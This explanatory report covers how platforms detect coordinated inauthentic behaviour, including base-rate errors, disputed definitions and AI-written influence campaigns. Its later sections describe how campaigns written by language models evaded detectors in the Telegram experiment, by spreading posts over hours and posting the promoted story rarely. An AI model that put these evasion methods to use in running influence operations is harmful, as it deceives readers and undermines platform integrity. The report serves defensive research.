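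The researchers compared old and new snapshots of profiles and flagged about 106,000 accounts that might have been repurposed. They relied mainly on changes of name and description rather than stance. The Turkish account had no political stance to change, so a stance detector would have had nothing to compare. Profile changes can be innocent. The @POTUS account passes openly from one American president to the next, and someone may rename an account after changing their own name. A platform can show followers an account's previous names, as Facebook does for popular pages, which reduces the deception without requiring the platform to decide who is innocent.

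### Did the Yandex strikes silence Russian accounts?

In October 2026 many people thought that a number of political accounts had suddenly fallen silent together, and that this showed they were under common control. Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that accounts supporting Germany's AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had gone quiet because Russians had been running them. Six of the most popular posts together drew 6.3 million views.

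The reasoning behind the claim was sensible, but the German accounts did not go silent. Strikes on Russian servers wouldn't stop people in Germany from posting, so a sudden silence would have been hard to explain by a shared interest in politics. But Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* reports that accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, only 4% fewer than a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, their Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Without those weeks for comparison, even a 30% drop might have been mistaken for proof.

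The chart that many people cited came from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic came from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that people had confused this kind of bot with social bots, which imitate human users on social media.

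Graphika's total could have hidden a small group that stopped posting, since 1,022 accounts were active that Sunday and 1,037 the week before. Vivdych (2026) makes this less likely, reporting in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* that the disinformation monitor LetsData found no break in the usual pattern of networks already linked to Russia. One of these networks kept its rhythm even though it had switched from promoting fake versions of the German newspaper *Die Welt* to promoting a fake site of Ukrinform, the Ukrainian news agency.

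An outage can still be useful evidence when accounts do fall silent. The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* reports that a network posting about British politics disappeared for 16 days after Israel struck Iran on 13 June 2025. The finding comes from Cyabra, a company that sells disinformation detection. If the accounts had seemed to be British, the gap would be good evidence that they were lying about their location. It would be weaker evidence that one organisation ran them, because the outage would also have silenced people in Iran who were acting independently.

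### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether shared changes of stance can distinguish accounts under common control from independent ones. The closest studies are about whether accounts that change sides are bots, and their findings conflict.

Ng and Carley studied 679,235 accounts and reported that about 1% had changed sides. Software labelled 53.7% of the accounts that changed sides as bots, compared with 32% of all the accounts. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives the bots' share as 45.2%, and its rates for bots and other users imply that nearly 4% of all accounts changed sides.

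By contrast, a bot detector flagged 68 of the 675 accounts that Poddar and colleagues studied, but when the researchers checked those 68 themselves, they found only one that was automated. The two studies used different detectors and different definitions of a change in stance. Ng and Carley compared only each account's first and last stances, so an account that posted slogans from both sides could count as having changed stance. Neither study establishes whether an operator was running accounts by hand or tests whether accounts with the same operator changed stance together.

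*Simulation of Stance Perturbations* (2023) suggests treating accounts as more suspicious the more often they change stance. This might expose careless operators, but it would also penalise people for being open to persuasion. The paper points out that researchers have observed very few stance changes, and that it would be unethical to create them by manipulating opinion on a real network.

A valid test would therefore have to use past operations. Researchers would need accounts known from other evidence, such as login records or leaked instructions, to share an operator, because identifying them by their similar opinions would make the test circular. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) acknowledges a similar limit on detecting coordination from timing. It says that without knowledge of private plans, "we cannot truly say that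 accounts are coordinating".

The comparison group would matter just as much. It should contain independent accounts that already held the same stance, posted about as often and followed the same news. It should also include party members and open campaign groups, which are the hardest to tell apart from fake accounts. If researchers compared fake accounts with a random sample of users, they might only learn that people interested in politics react to political news.

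People who didn't know which accounts were fake would have to check the stances before and after each shift, in case the software had misread a new phrase the same way in every account. The researchers should then try the method on an operation it hadn't learned from, and report both how many fake accounts it found and how many party members and campaigners it flagged.

Outsiders would struggle to run this test because platforms hold the login records. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for internal platform data, but Holnburger writes that the procedures are slow and that platforms often refuse. A platform could run the test itself, but if its login records already link a group of accounts to one operator, it can act without knowing whether the accounts ever changed sides. A shared change of stance would be more useful for deciding which accounts' records to examine.

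## Genuine users who look like manipulators, and manipulators who look genuine

Because manipulators are rare on real platforms, a detector that does well in a test with equal numbers of each group may still flag more genuine users than manipulators.

### The effect of rarity

Suppose a platform has one million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are inauthentic. Its detector has a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 11%, meaning that it wrongly flags 11% of genuine users. It will flag 8,800 of the inauthentic accounts, but also 108,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Only about 7.5% of the accounts it flags are inauthentic. The general formula is:

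precision = (inauthentic share × recall) ÷ (inauthentic share × recall + genuine share × false-positive rate)

In a test where half the accounts are inauthentic, the same detector has a precision of 89%. If its false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 11%, it would flag only 990 genuine users on the platform and have a precision of 90% there. A platform can lower its false-positive rate by requiring stronger evidence to flag an account, but it will then miss more manipulators. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* that misses let harm grow and false positives erode trust.

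The 88% and 11% are roughly the rates one might infer from the published recall of 0.88 and precision of 0.89 for the classifier that measures changes in accounts' habits. But those figures are averages across campaign accounts and genuine ones, so one can't work out the false-positive rate from them. In a balanced test, a detector that caught 80% of manipulators and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine users would have the same averages as one that caught 96% and wrongly flagged 20%. On the platform with a million accounts, the first would flag 39,600 genuine users and the second 198,000.

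In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) applied the bot detector Botometer to accounts they had matched to American voter records. If Botometer's scores were accurate probabilities, at least 70% of the accounts scoring 0.7 or more would have been automated. When the researchers examined samples of these accounts by hand, only about 1% of those belonging to ordinary voters seemed automated, and the highest share in any group was about 7%. They didn't establish why, but matching accounts to voters had probably already excluded most bots, leaving mainly genuine users, some of whom Botometer misjudged.

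The same arithmetic makes tips valuable. If a journalist's report leads investigators to a group in which half the accounts are inauthentic, a detector will be right about 89% of the accounts it flags there, even though it would be wrong about most of those it flagged across the whole platform.

### What counts as inauthentic?

These calculations depend on knowing which accounts are inauthentic. But the legal scholar evelyn douek argued in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020) that defining coordination and inauthenticity is "far from a value-free judgment call". She wrote that both are matters of degree, and that almost everyone who posts online is trying to game the algorithms a little.

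Douek's main example was Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa in June 2020. TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music had reserved tickets without intending to go. They deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and shared advice on getting phone numbers so they could register with false details. Many people found this funny. Douek asked how they would have reacted if followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to Joe Biden.

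Gleicher replied that the prank would not have met Facebook's definition of CIB, because it involved no fake accounts and misled people outside the platform, not Facebook's users. The same reasoning would apply to a prank against Biden. But it depends on whom the company chooses to protect, and another company could reasonably choose differently.

Douek also described 14 large Facebook pages that presented themselves as independent but published the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative site, at the same time and with the same text. Facebook decided that this was not CIB either, since the accounts weren't fake. Months later it acknowledged that the pages had broken its rules on branded content.

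Platforms can also classify the same operation differently. François and douek cite Spamouflage, a political operation based in China that used spam techniques. As of 2021, Google and Twitter had included it in their disclosures of influence operations, but Facebook had not included it in its CIB reports. The companies may have seen different activity on their services, though François and douek think differences between their ambiguous policies are the simplest explanation.

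An account with a stock photograph and an invented name, posing as an ordinary voter, is still inauthentic under any of these policies. But a detector's measured accuracy depends on how researchers label the less obvious cases. If a coordination detector flagged the 14 pages, the result would be a false positive under Facebook's definition of CIB, but a correct detection under a definition that included pages with hidden commercial ties.

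### The teenagers of Turning Point Action

In September 2020 the Washington Post revealed a campaign in which real people posted messages assigned to them. The investigation, carried by the Daily Herald as *Pro-Trump group pays teens to post online*, reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organisation, was paying teenagers in Arizona, some of them minors, to post in support of Trump. The teenagers replied to news stories and prominent Democrats, often claiming that postal voting would lead to fraud or that officials were exaggerating the number of COVID-19 deaths.

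The teenagers copied their lines from a shared online document. People familiar with the work said the teenagers posted each line only a limited number of times to avoid automated detection, and one participant described instructions to change the beginning and end of each message. Even so, about two dozen Twitter accounts posted 4,401 tweets with identical content, so copy matching could have found the group.

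Copy matching couldn't have shown that the teenagers were being paid to post. Turning Point Action's field director called the posts "sincere political activism conducted by real people". The head of Rally Forge, the marketing firm running the programme, compared the shared documents to those that campaign phone banks use. That is a reasonable defence of the repeated wording, since campaigns have long given volunteers scripts. But someone who answers a call from a phone bank usually knows that a campaign is calling, while readers of these comments had no way to tell that the writers were being paid. The teenagers may have believed what they wrote and still misled people about why they were posting. The Post learned about the payments by talking to people who knew of the programme, including the father of two participants.

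Twitter suspended at least 20 accounts under rules that prohibited paying people to amplify messages artificially, even if each person used only one account. Facebook gave a different reason, the use of fake accounts, when it announced in October that it had removed 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts and banned Rally Forge (Gleicher, 2020, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*). Many of the fake accounts had stock profile photographs and posed as right-leaning Americans, though some had posed as left-leaning ones in 2018. After Facebook's software caught most of them, the operators turned to "thinly veiled personas", whose names were slight variations on the operators' own.

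The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* found that the vast majority of the network's content was fairly standard advocacy, but that many of the comments came from people who didn't exist. Because of these fake commenters, Facebook could act without deciding how to treat a teenager who is paid to post opinions from a single account under their own name. Twitter's rule did cover that teenager, so whether the same person counted as a manipulator depended partly on the platform.

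### Rules for real people who cause harm together

Facebook's focus on fake accounts also left it poorly prepared for "Stop the Steal", the movement that disputed Trump's election defeat. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, an internal review found that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm", according to the Inquirer's *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes*.

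In September 2021 Facebook extended its network removals to real accounts. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) defined "coordinated social harm" as mostly authentic users organising to break the platform's rules systematically. Facebook first applied the policy to people associated with Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. It removed about 150 accounts, Pages and groups and blocked links to the network's websites, but did not ban all content about the movement.

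This policy depends much more on content than the rule against CIB does. The organisers' coordination justified a broader penalty only because their posts had repeatedly broken other rules, including those on hate speech, incitement and harmful health misinformation. The misinformation rule requires a judgement about truth. Many protest movements have organisers who use real accounts and amplify each other's posts, so Facebook had to consider what Querdenken's members were saying in order to treat it differently.

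A second extension relied more on behaviour. In December 2021 Meta (2021) announced a rule against "brigading", under which it would remove "adversarial networks" whose members post or comment en masse to harass or silence people. It applied the rule to a network in Italy and France.

Fans of Korean pop had done something similar on Twitter the year before. The Intercept (2020) reports that they flooded hashtags such as #WhiteLivesMatter with videos of their favourite performers, drowning out white supremacists trying to use the hashtags. An analyst quoted by Coda Story said the fans wanted to wipe out far-right campaigns before they could spread. Read literally, Meta's rule would cover this, since the fans were posting repetitively and together to silence others. Meta could say that the fans were not "adversarial", but it would then be judging their cause as well as their behaviour.

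Documented cases of platforms wrongly removing fans, activists or diaspora groups for coordination are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. As François and douek explain, platforms usually report accounts removed for spam only as part of a total, so outsiders can't check who ran them.

### Supersharers

One person can also post enough to look like an operation. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues studied 664,391 registered American voters who were active on Twitter around the 2020 presidential election. They found that 2,107 "supersharers", or 0.3% of the group, posted 80% of its tweets linking to fake news sources.

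They defined "fake news" as material from sites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial processes that make news reliable. They judged sites rather than individual stories. When they checked 50 tweets linking to these sites, they found that fact-checkers had debunked the main claim in 17 of the stories, compared with one for 50 tweets linking to other sites.

About 5% of the voters followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. They posted about 16 links to political news a day, and fewer than three of those led to fake news sources.

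From a hand-checked Botometer sample, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1% of supersharers were bots. Supersharers posted at similar times of day to other users and were no more likely to use apps that can post automatically. But retweets made up 75% of their tweets, compared with 33% for the average voter in the study. Their average age was 58, and 59% were women. The researchers couldn't rule out more sophisticated automation, but thought the most likely explanation was that most of these people were repeatedly retweeting by hand.

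They also suggested that the lack of automation may explain why many supersharers escaped Twitter's purges of inauthentic accounts. By December 2021 Twitter had suspended 23% of them, but 85% of those suspensions came in January 2021, after the election. Twitter's reasons for the suspensions and the supersharers' motives are unknown.

If a platform removed supersharers for being manipulators, nearly all of the removals would be false positives, because these were real people who were open about who they were. But the researchers estimated that if Twitter had identified the supersharers from their posts in August 2020 and suspended them, the whole group would have shared 67% less fake news from September to November, assuming that nobody came back with a new account. Twitter would have had to suspend 1,639 people, and it would have needed ratings of news sites to identify them.

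### Politicians and willing participants

Some manipulators also work through real accounts. In October 2020 Facebook removed a network linked to the youth wing of Azerbaijan's ruling party. Its members mainly used authentic accounts to create thousands of Pages that looked like other people's profiles, then left comments praising the government. A search for fake accounts would have missed much of this, but the network's behaviour left other traces. The comments appeared in what seemed to be regular shifts during weekday working hours, and most reactions to them came from within the network.

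Prominent people who spread falsehoods under their own names don't need manipulative methods. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found politicians and influencers such as Donald Trump Jr. among the biggest spreaders of unreliable news on Twitter. A similarity network might group followers who repost a politician within minutes, but the grouping would reflect the politician's popularity.

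During the 2024 presidential campaign, Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, repeated a rumour about immigrants. Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, and a colleague write that Vance admitted the story could "turn out to be false". Moderators judging accounts by their behaviour had no grounds to act against either man, since neither was hiding who he was.

Other campaigns begin with operators and then attract people who sincerely believe the message. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, by Starbird, Arif and Wilson, compared three cases. According to Kalenský's summary of the study, the Internet Research Agency's work on American politics was highly coordinated, while the campaign against the White Helmets and the conspiracy theories about terrorist attacks were less coordinated. The people behind such campaigns may shape an online community over time,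 until its members spread the desired messages without knowing where they came from. Axios' *Human actors are changing the spread of disinformation* (2019) likened the change to replacing employees with volunteers.

*Influence and Improvisation* (Starbird, DiResta and DeButts, 2023) found a similar mixture of people behind false claims of voter fraud during the 2020 election. Political operatives, partisan media and other influencers worked alongside ordinary people, who produced misleading claims as well as repeating them. A rule against inauthentic accounts gives a platform no reason to remove a voter who misunderstood something at a polling station and posted a photograph of it.

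Kalenský concludes that platforms should consider a campaign's content and aims as well as its behaviour. If they judge behaviour alone, he argues, manipulators can learn from the rules how to avoid enforcement. Starbird, Arif and Wilson cautiously suggested something similar, but warned that it could conflict with freedom of speech. A platform that judged posts by a campaign's aims might punish sincere believers for sharing an operator's opinion. It would also have to work out those aims, which may be harder than checking a claim.

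### Reducing the errors and their cost

The supersharer study shows how much it matters to include very active honest users in the comparison group. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues calculated which users would have been affected if Twitter had limited everyone's daily retweets. They compared supersharers with a random sample of voters and with the 11,199 people who posted most of the political news from other sources.

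| Daily limit | Random voters affected | Heavy sharers of other political news affected | Supersharers affected | Supersharers' fake news blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 retweets | 0.9% | 47.7% | 87.7% | 42.4% |
| 100 retweets | 0.2% | 20.9% | 65.0% | 26.6% |
| 200 retweets | 0.01% | 7.7% | 34.7% | 12.5% |

The limit of 50 seems to distinguish supersharers from random voters almost perfectly, but it does much worse at distinguishing them from people who shared a lot of other political news. Even allowing for the overlap between supersharers and this second group, the limit would have affected more people who weren't supersharers than people who were. It would also have blocked 45.6% of the supersharers' tweets that did not link to fake news, slightly more than the proportion of their fake news it would have blocked. The number of retweets was a good sign of how politically active somebody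 was, but a poor guide to whether their news was reliable.

A platform can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. For inauthentic behaviour that falls short of CIB, Gleicher listed warnings, temporary restrictions and lower ranking as alternatives to removal. Asking 108,900 genuine users to confirm a phone number would annoy them, but suspending them would be far worse. However, people whose posts are ranked lower, unlike those who lose an account, may never find out and so may not appeal.

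Human review can remove many false positives before any penalty. Suppose the imaginary platform's reviewers examine all 117,700 flagged accounts, and confirm 90% of the inauthentic ones and mistakenly confirm 1% of the genuine ones. That would leave 7,920 inauthentic accounts and 1,089 genuine ones flagged, raising precision from 7.5% to 88%.

The improvement depends on reviewers using evidence that won't lead them to repeat the detector's mistakes. A dedicated campaigner may post very often, copy the party's wording and share the same links as other members, all out of enthusiasm. A reviewer who looks only at those habits will see three suspicious signs and probably confirm the detector's mistake. Login records, payments and the identity of the people running the accounts are more useful because a campaigner's enthusiasm doesn't affect them. But this evidence takes longer to collect, and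 a platform could hardly collect it for more than 100,000 accounts.

Reviewers can also recognise that a suspicious-looking community is genuine. In 2019, after other platforms had found coordinated propaganda about the Hong Kong protests, Reddit examined its own forums on the subject. It found a good deal of low-quality, one-sided material in two of them, but said this "seems to be happening in a genuine way" (quoted in François and douek). Reddit found no sign of widespread coordination and said the material didn't break its rules.

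Expert investigators make mistakes too. In February 2019, Twitter announced that it had wrongly linked 228 accounts to Russia and now associated them with Venezuela. An independent researcher had pointed out the inconsistency.

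## Whether the signals survive accounts run by AI

Researchers developed most coordination detectors on campaigns whose operators pasted the same text, shared the same links or posted at the same moments. Operators can now use a language model to give each account its own wording, schedule and personality with little extra work. If that removes the patterns these detectors rely on, behavioural moderation that works on past campaigns may fail on future ones.

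The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that traditional bot farms were easier to detect because they needed a lot of labour and posted in repetitive patterns, and that AI has eroded many of these advantages for detection. An operator can now post hundreds of different messages without paying hundreds of writers. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* also warns that bots using language models make posting rates and follower counts unreliable as signs of automation.

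On the optimistic view, the signals survive because a campaign's accounts must promote the same candidate, claim or cause to be of use to a client, so they have something in common however much their wording and timing vary. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes simulated debates in which individual AI messages looked like those of ordinary users and their influence showed only in the total. Adding 80 AI agents on one side raised the proportion of opponents by 12.5% in a debate about abortion and by 33.2% in one about capitalism. Automation may also create patterns of its own. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even when no human directs them.

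However, accounts with a common goal are only certain to share a message, and genuine supporters of a cause share one too. The trace that remains may be too weak to distinguish AI-run accounts from genuine supporters, or a platform may have to read the posts to see it.

### Hiding AI-written campaigns in real Telegram data

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how much of the trace remains when a language model writes the campaign. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels published between March and August 2025, which included the war between Israel and Iran. They then inserted campaigns written by a language model into their copy of the data, without posting anything to Telegram. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew which channels took part, which outsiders can rarely know about a real operation.

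The researchers tried 20 versions of the campaign, varying the wording, timing, links, number of channels and number of posts. A typical version had ten invented channels, each of which copied the style of a real channel and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news. In most versions, each invented channel also published four posts a day promoting a fictional story, such as one about a relief group diverting aid convoys. Five detectors then ranked all the channels, real and invented, by how suspicious they looked.

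The main score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel ranks above a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors used familiar signals:

| What the detector compared | Campaigns that left this trace | Campaigns that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | About chance |
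| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

Each of the five detectors worked only against the behaviour it was designed to find. Only the one that compared posting times ignored the content of posts entirely, and it did no better than guessing once the channels spread their posts over six hours. Another detector, which looked for similar words, still scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on reworded stories with distinctive names, but only 0.63 when the campaign had five channels.

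The fifth detector compared the meanings of posts, using software that converts each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. This detector scored 1.00 against every campaign that published its story four times a day, regardless of the wording, timing or number of channels. The result supports the optimistic view, since the common goal was detectable. But the detector had to process what the posts meant, so it depends on their content even though it doesn't check whether they are true.

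Campaigns that posted less often were much harder to find. When each channel promoted a vague story only once a day, the detector scored 0.94 if the channels simply reworded the story and 0.87 if each retold it in its own persona. Despite these high scores, on average only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the reworded campaign, and usually none belonged to the persona campaign.

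How the detector measures the tie between two channels helps explain this. It uses the same kind of formula as the similarity score for reposts, but counts pairs of matching posts. Suppose two campaign channels each publish 14 posts in a day and four of them match. Their tie is 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29. Two real news channels that each publish 100 posts and have ten matching pairs score 0.10, so the campaign channels rank above them. If the campaign channels cut back to one matching post out of 11, their tie falls to 0.09 and they rank below the news channels.

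A platform could lower its threshold, but it would then flag many genuine channels. To find eight of the ten channels in the persona campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about 32 if all 195 were active. It wrongly flagged between 27% and 30% of the channels aligned with Iran, those offering alternative views of geopolitics and those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compared words, however, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war with Iran, though there were only eight. The channels most at risk were those that relayed the same sources, so a method that takes no account of politics can still penalise one political group more than another.

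Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran some of the campaigns in a simulation where a language model played 100 of the real channels, and every detector failed. The one that compared meanings scored between 0.57 and 0.61, mainly because the simulated channels were about 40 times more similar to each other than the real ones. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first test, which diluted their story. If genuine users let AI write more of their posts, accounts on real platforms could also become more alike, which would make campaigns harder to distinguish.

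Some of the simulated channels retold a campaign's story in their own posts, and the detector wrongly flagged these channels, among others. On a real platform, the people a campaign has persuaded could likewise be the most likely to be mistaken for its members.

The detectors in the experiment used only what outsiders can see, while a platform could also use login records and registration details. On the other hand, the invented campaigns ran for just two weeks on new channels and didn't respond to detection, though a real operator might.

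### Older bot detectors

Tests of detectors that judge accounts one at a time have produced mixed results. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) applied two older detectors to accounts run by language models. Their F1 scores fell only slightly, from 0.757 to 0.708 and from 0.855 to 0.827. Both detectors relied mainly on profiles and individual tweets, which language models can imitate, so the small drop is somewhat surprising.

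Botometer did worse on a real network that used ChatGPT to write its tweets. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) reports that Botometer, which had been trained on bots that predated ChatGPT, rated most of the accounts as human-like. But the accounts linked to the same websites, used similar hashtags and interacted with each other. In the behaviour-change study, methods based on shared reposts and timing scored 0.99 on this same network, so the accounts were still detectable as a group.

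Newer simulated networks also disguise how their accounts connect. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that earlier AI-run networks remained detectable because their members had unnatural patterns of connections. They simulated 1,000 AI accounts whose connections looked more like those of human users. Detectors that examine text and those that examine connections both became substantially worse at identifying the accounts. The more reassuring results from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of what a capable operator could do now. But the simulated accounts never had to win followers on a real platform or avoid its security checks, so the study doesn't show that such a network would survive there.

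### Forecasts of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, set out the best-known forecast of where this could lead. *Science* published the paper in 2026. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- pursue common objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt to people's responses as they happen;
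- need little human oversight;
- can work across several platforms.

The paper is a policy argument, not an experiment, and it gives no example of a swarm that meets all five conditions. It documents that language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and that deepfakes and invented news outlets have appeared in election campaigns. It goes much further in predicting that one person might run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in a message and create the impression that opposing groups agree. Schroeder and colleagues call their statements about the resulting harms to democracy "conditional claims" and say the harms depend on how platforms, governments and the media respond.

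They also predict that varied posting times and natural-sounding language will let swarms evade detectors that look for synchronized activity. This prediction has experimental support, since the timing detector in the Telegram study failed against campaigns that did little more than spread out their posts. Filippo Menczer, one of the paper's authors, helped develop the standard method for finding coordinated clusters.

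Even so, Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for unusual coordination instead of judging the content of posts, so that nobody has to be the central arbiter of truth. They recommend this even though they describe fact-checkers as remarkably accurate and consistent. They want detection to raise the operator's costs and the risk of discovery, but they don't expect it to stop every campaign, and they accept that swarms may learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements.

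The Telegram experiment complicates two of their recommendations. First, only the detector that processed meaning coped with both varied wording and varied timing, so a platform may have to read posts closely even if it never judges their truth. Second, they propose testing detectors on simulated swarms, but a simulation whose ordinary users all sound alike could make a good detector look useless. Researchers would need to check how varied those users are before trusting the results.

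### What Meta found in 2026

The networks that platforms are finding fall well short of these swarms. In its August 2026 threat report, Meta said it had not yet seen hostile groups make extensive use of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. But it found generative AI in every network covered by the report's chapter on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Some used it only for profile photographs, while others automated the production of text, images and video. A year earlier, AI-generated content had been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups.

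Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, changed its organisation more than its technology. By late 2024 it was trying to run huge numbers of crude advertisements, usually a picture with a few words and no link. Meta's software typically blocked them before anyone saw them. The campaign stopped suddenly in late January 2026, returned in March to target Hungary before its election, and went back to France and Germany in late May.

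The organisations behind Doppelganger started several smaller campaigns with different tactics. One, linked to the Russian company Social Design Agency, used 21 accounts and Pages to promote false local news brands in the EU and Ukraine. Another, run by ANO Dialog, supported a party in Armenia's June 2026 election and used AI to make videos of invented people that matched their profile photographs. Small, varied campaigns give a similarity detector less to compare, but they may also reach fewer people. The Social Design Agency's Pages had only about 1,300 followers.

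A common goal can still expose accounts whose wording varies, as the Israeli "Mother-Child" network illustrates. Its automated accounts used AI to tailor comments to each post, so a search for copied text could have missed them. But they all had to keep commenting on the network's main accounts.

Meta concludes that behavioural detection "remains effective" against networks that use AI, because it identified such networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. This is good evidence that using AI doesn't make a network undetectable, but it doesn't show how often detection succeeds, since Meta has no count of the networks it missed. Meta also acknowledges that it found one network, which promoted a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, after reviewing information from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

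The technical evidence may stay useful longer than patterns in the posts. A language model can reword a message, but operators still have to pay for the phone numbers, devices and internet connections that accounts need, or buy ready-made accounts. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use in fraud, and had no posts for a detector to read.

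Many operators also remain careless. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write original articles for its false news sites, then had different accounts post identical messages in quick succession. A Russian network aimed at Hungary renamed its dormant Pages all at once just before its campaign began. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 Burke Institute articles OpenAI reviewed were copied from elsewhere online, and the commercial spam networks on Japanese X were even cruder.

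Existing signals will therefore keep catching some operators while these habits last. But careless networks are the easiest to find, so they are probably overrepresented in published cases. Some operators are also trying to automate more of their work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked users who asked ChatGPT to help them manage accounts on several platforms.

### Invented journalists and an unwitting research staff

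Some operations use AI without needing many social media accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two cases, one from Iran and one from Russia.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", invented seven Western journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). When a real outlet publishes such an article, readers may share it for ordinary reasons from genuine accounts. A platform that examines those accounts will find nothing wrong, because the deception took place between the supposed journalist and the editor. The operation also posted comments in bulk, which platforms would have had a better chance of detecting.

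In the Russian case, "Dark Clark", the operators appear to have used a false identity to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local staff, who apparently did their research in good faith. They don't seem to have known who they were working for. Much of what the centre published was their original work, not AI-generated text. If one of these employees shared their own research under their own name, neither the account nor its behaviour would look false.

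The Russian operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Fact-checking might have been more useful against these than looking for suspicious accounts, because a journalist could have exposed a forgery without knowing who had made it.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. AI can evidently make an operation more efficient without leaving any AI-written text on a social platform.

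OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. Some of the evidence about what the operations achieved comes from the operators, who told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories. They had reason to exaggerate, but even if they did, the two cases show that an operation can seek influence through editors and employees, which a platform's behavioural signals can't detect.

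OpenAI could investigate because the operators used its service, and its tip about the Burke Institute led Meta to accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* therefore urges AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies have done over the past decade. But such reports can cover only the models that these companies run themselves. Researchers in the Telegram experiment wrote all their campaigns with a model that anyone can download, and an operator who did the same would leave no record with an AI company.

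## Friction: making sharing and account creation slower or dearer

A platform that can't reliably tell fake accounts from real ones can still make manipulation harder by adding friction, which makes actions such as sharing a post or opening an account slower, more laborious or more expensive. Friction doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post is true, and some kinds don't require anyone to decide whether an account is genuine.

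### Who pays for friction

Some friction applies to everyone, such as a pop-up before each share, a request to comment first, or a limit on how many people can receive a forwarded message at once. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, propose teaching people the platform's own rules when they try to share something. Such measures could hinder manipulation because a pause may make people reconsider before they pass on an operator's message, and an obstacle will reduce shares even if nobody reconsiders.

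Friction that applies to everyone slows down people who share a lot, honest or not, much more than it slows down bots. If an extra step takes three seconds, someone who shares five posts a day loses 15 seconds, while a troll-farm employee who shares 500 by hand loses 25 minutes. A program loses almost no time, because it can wait on a thousand accounts at once. A puzzle that software can't solve would change this, but a language model could probably pass a quiz about a platform's rules.

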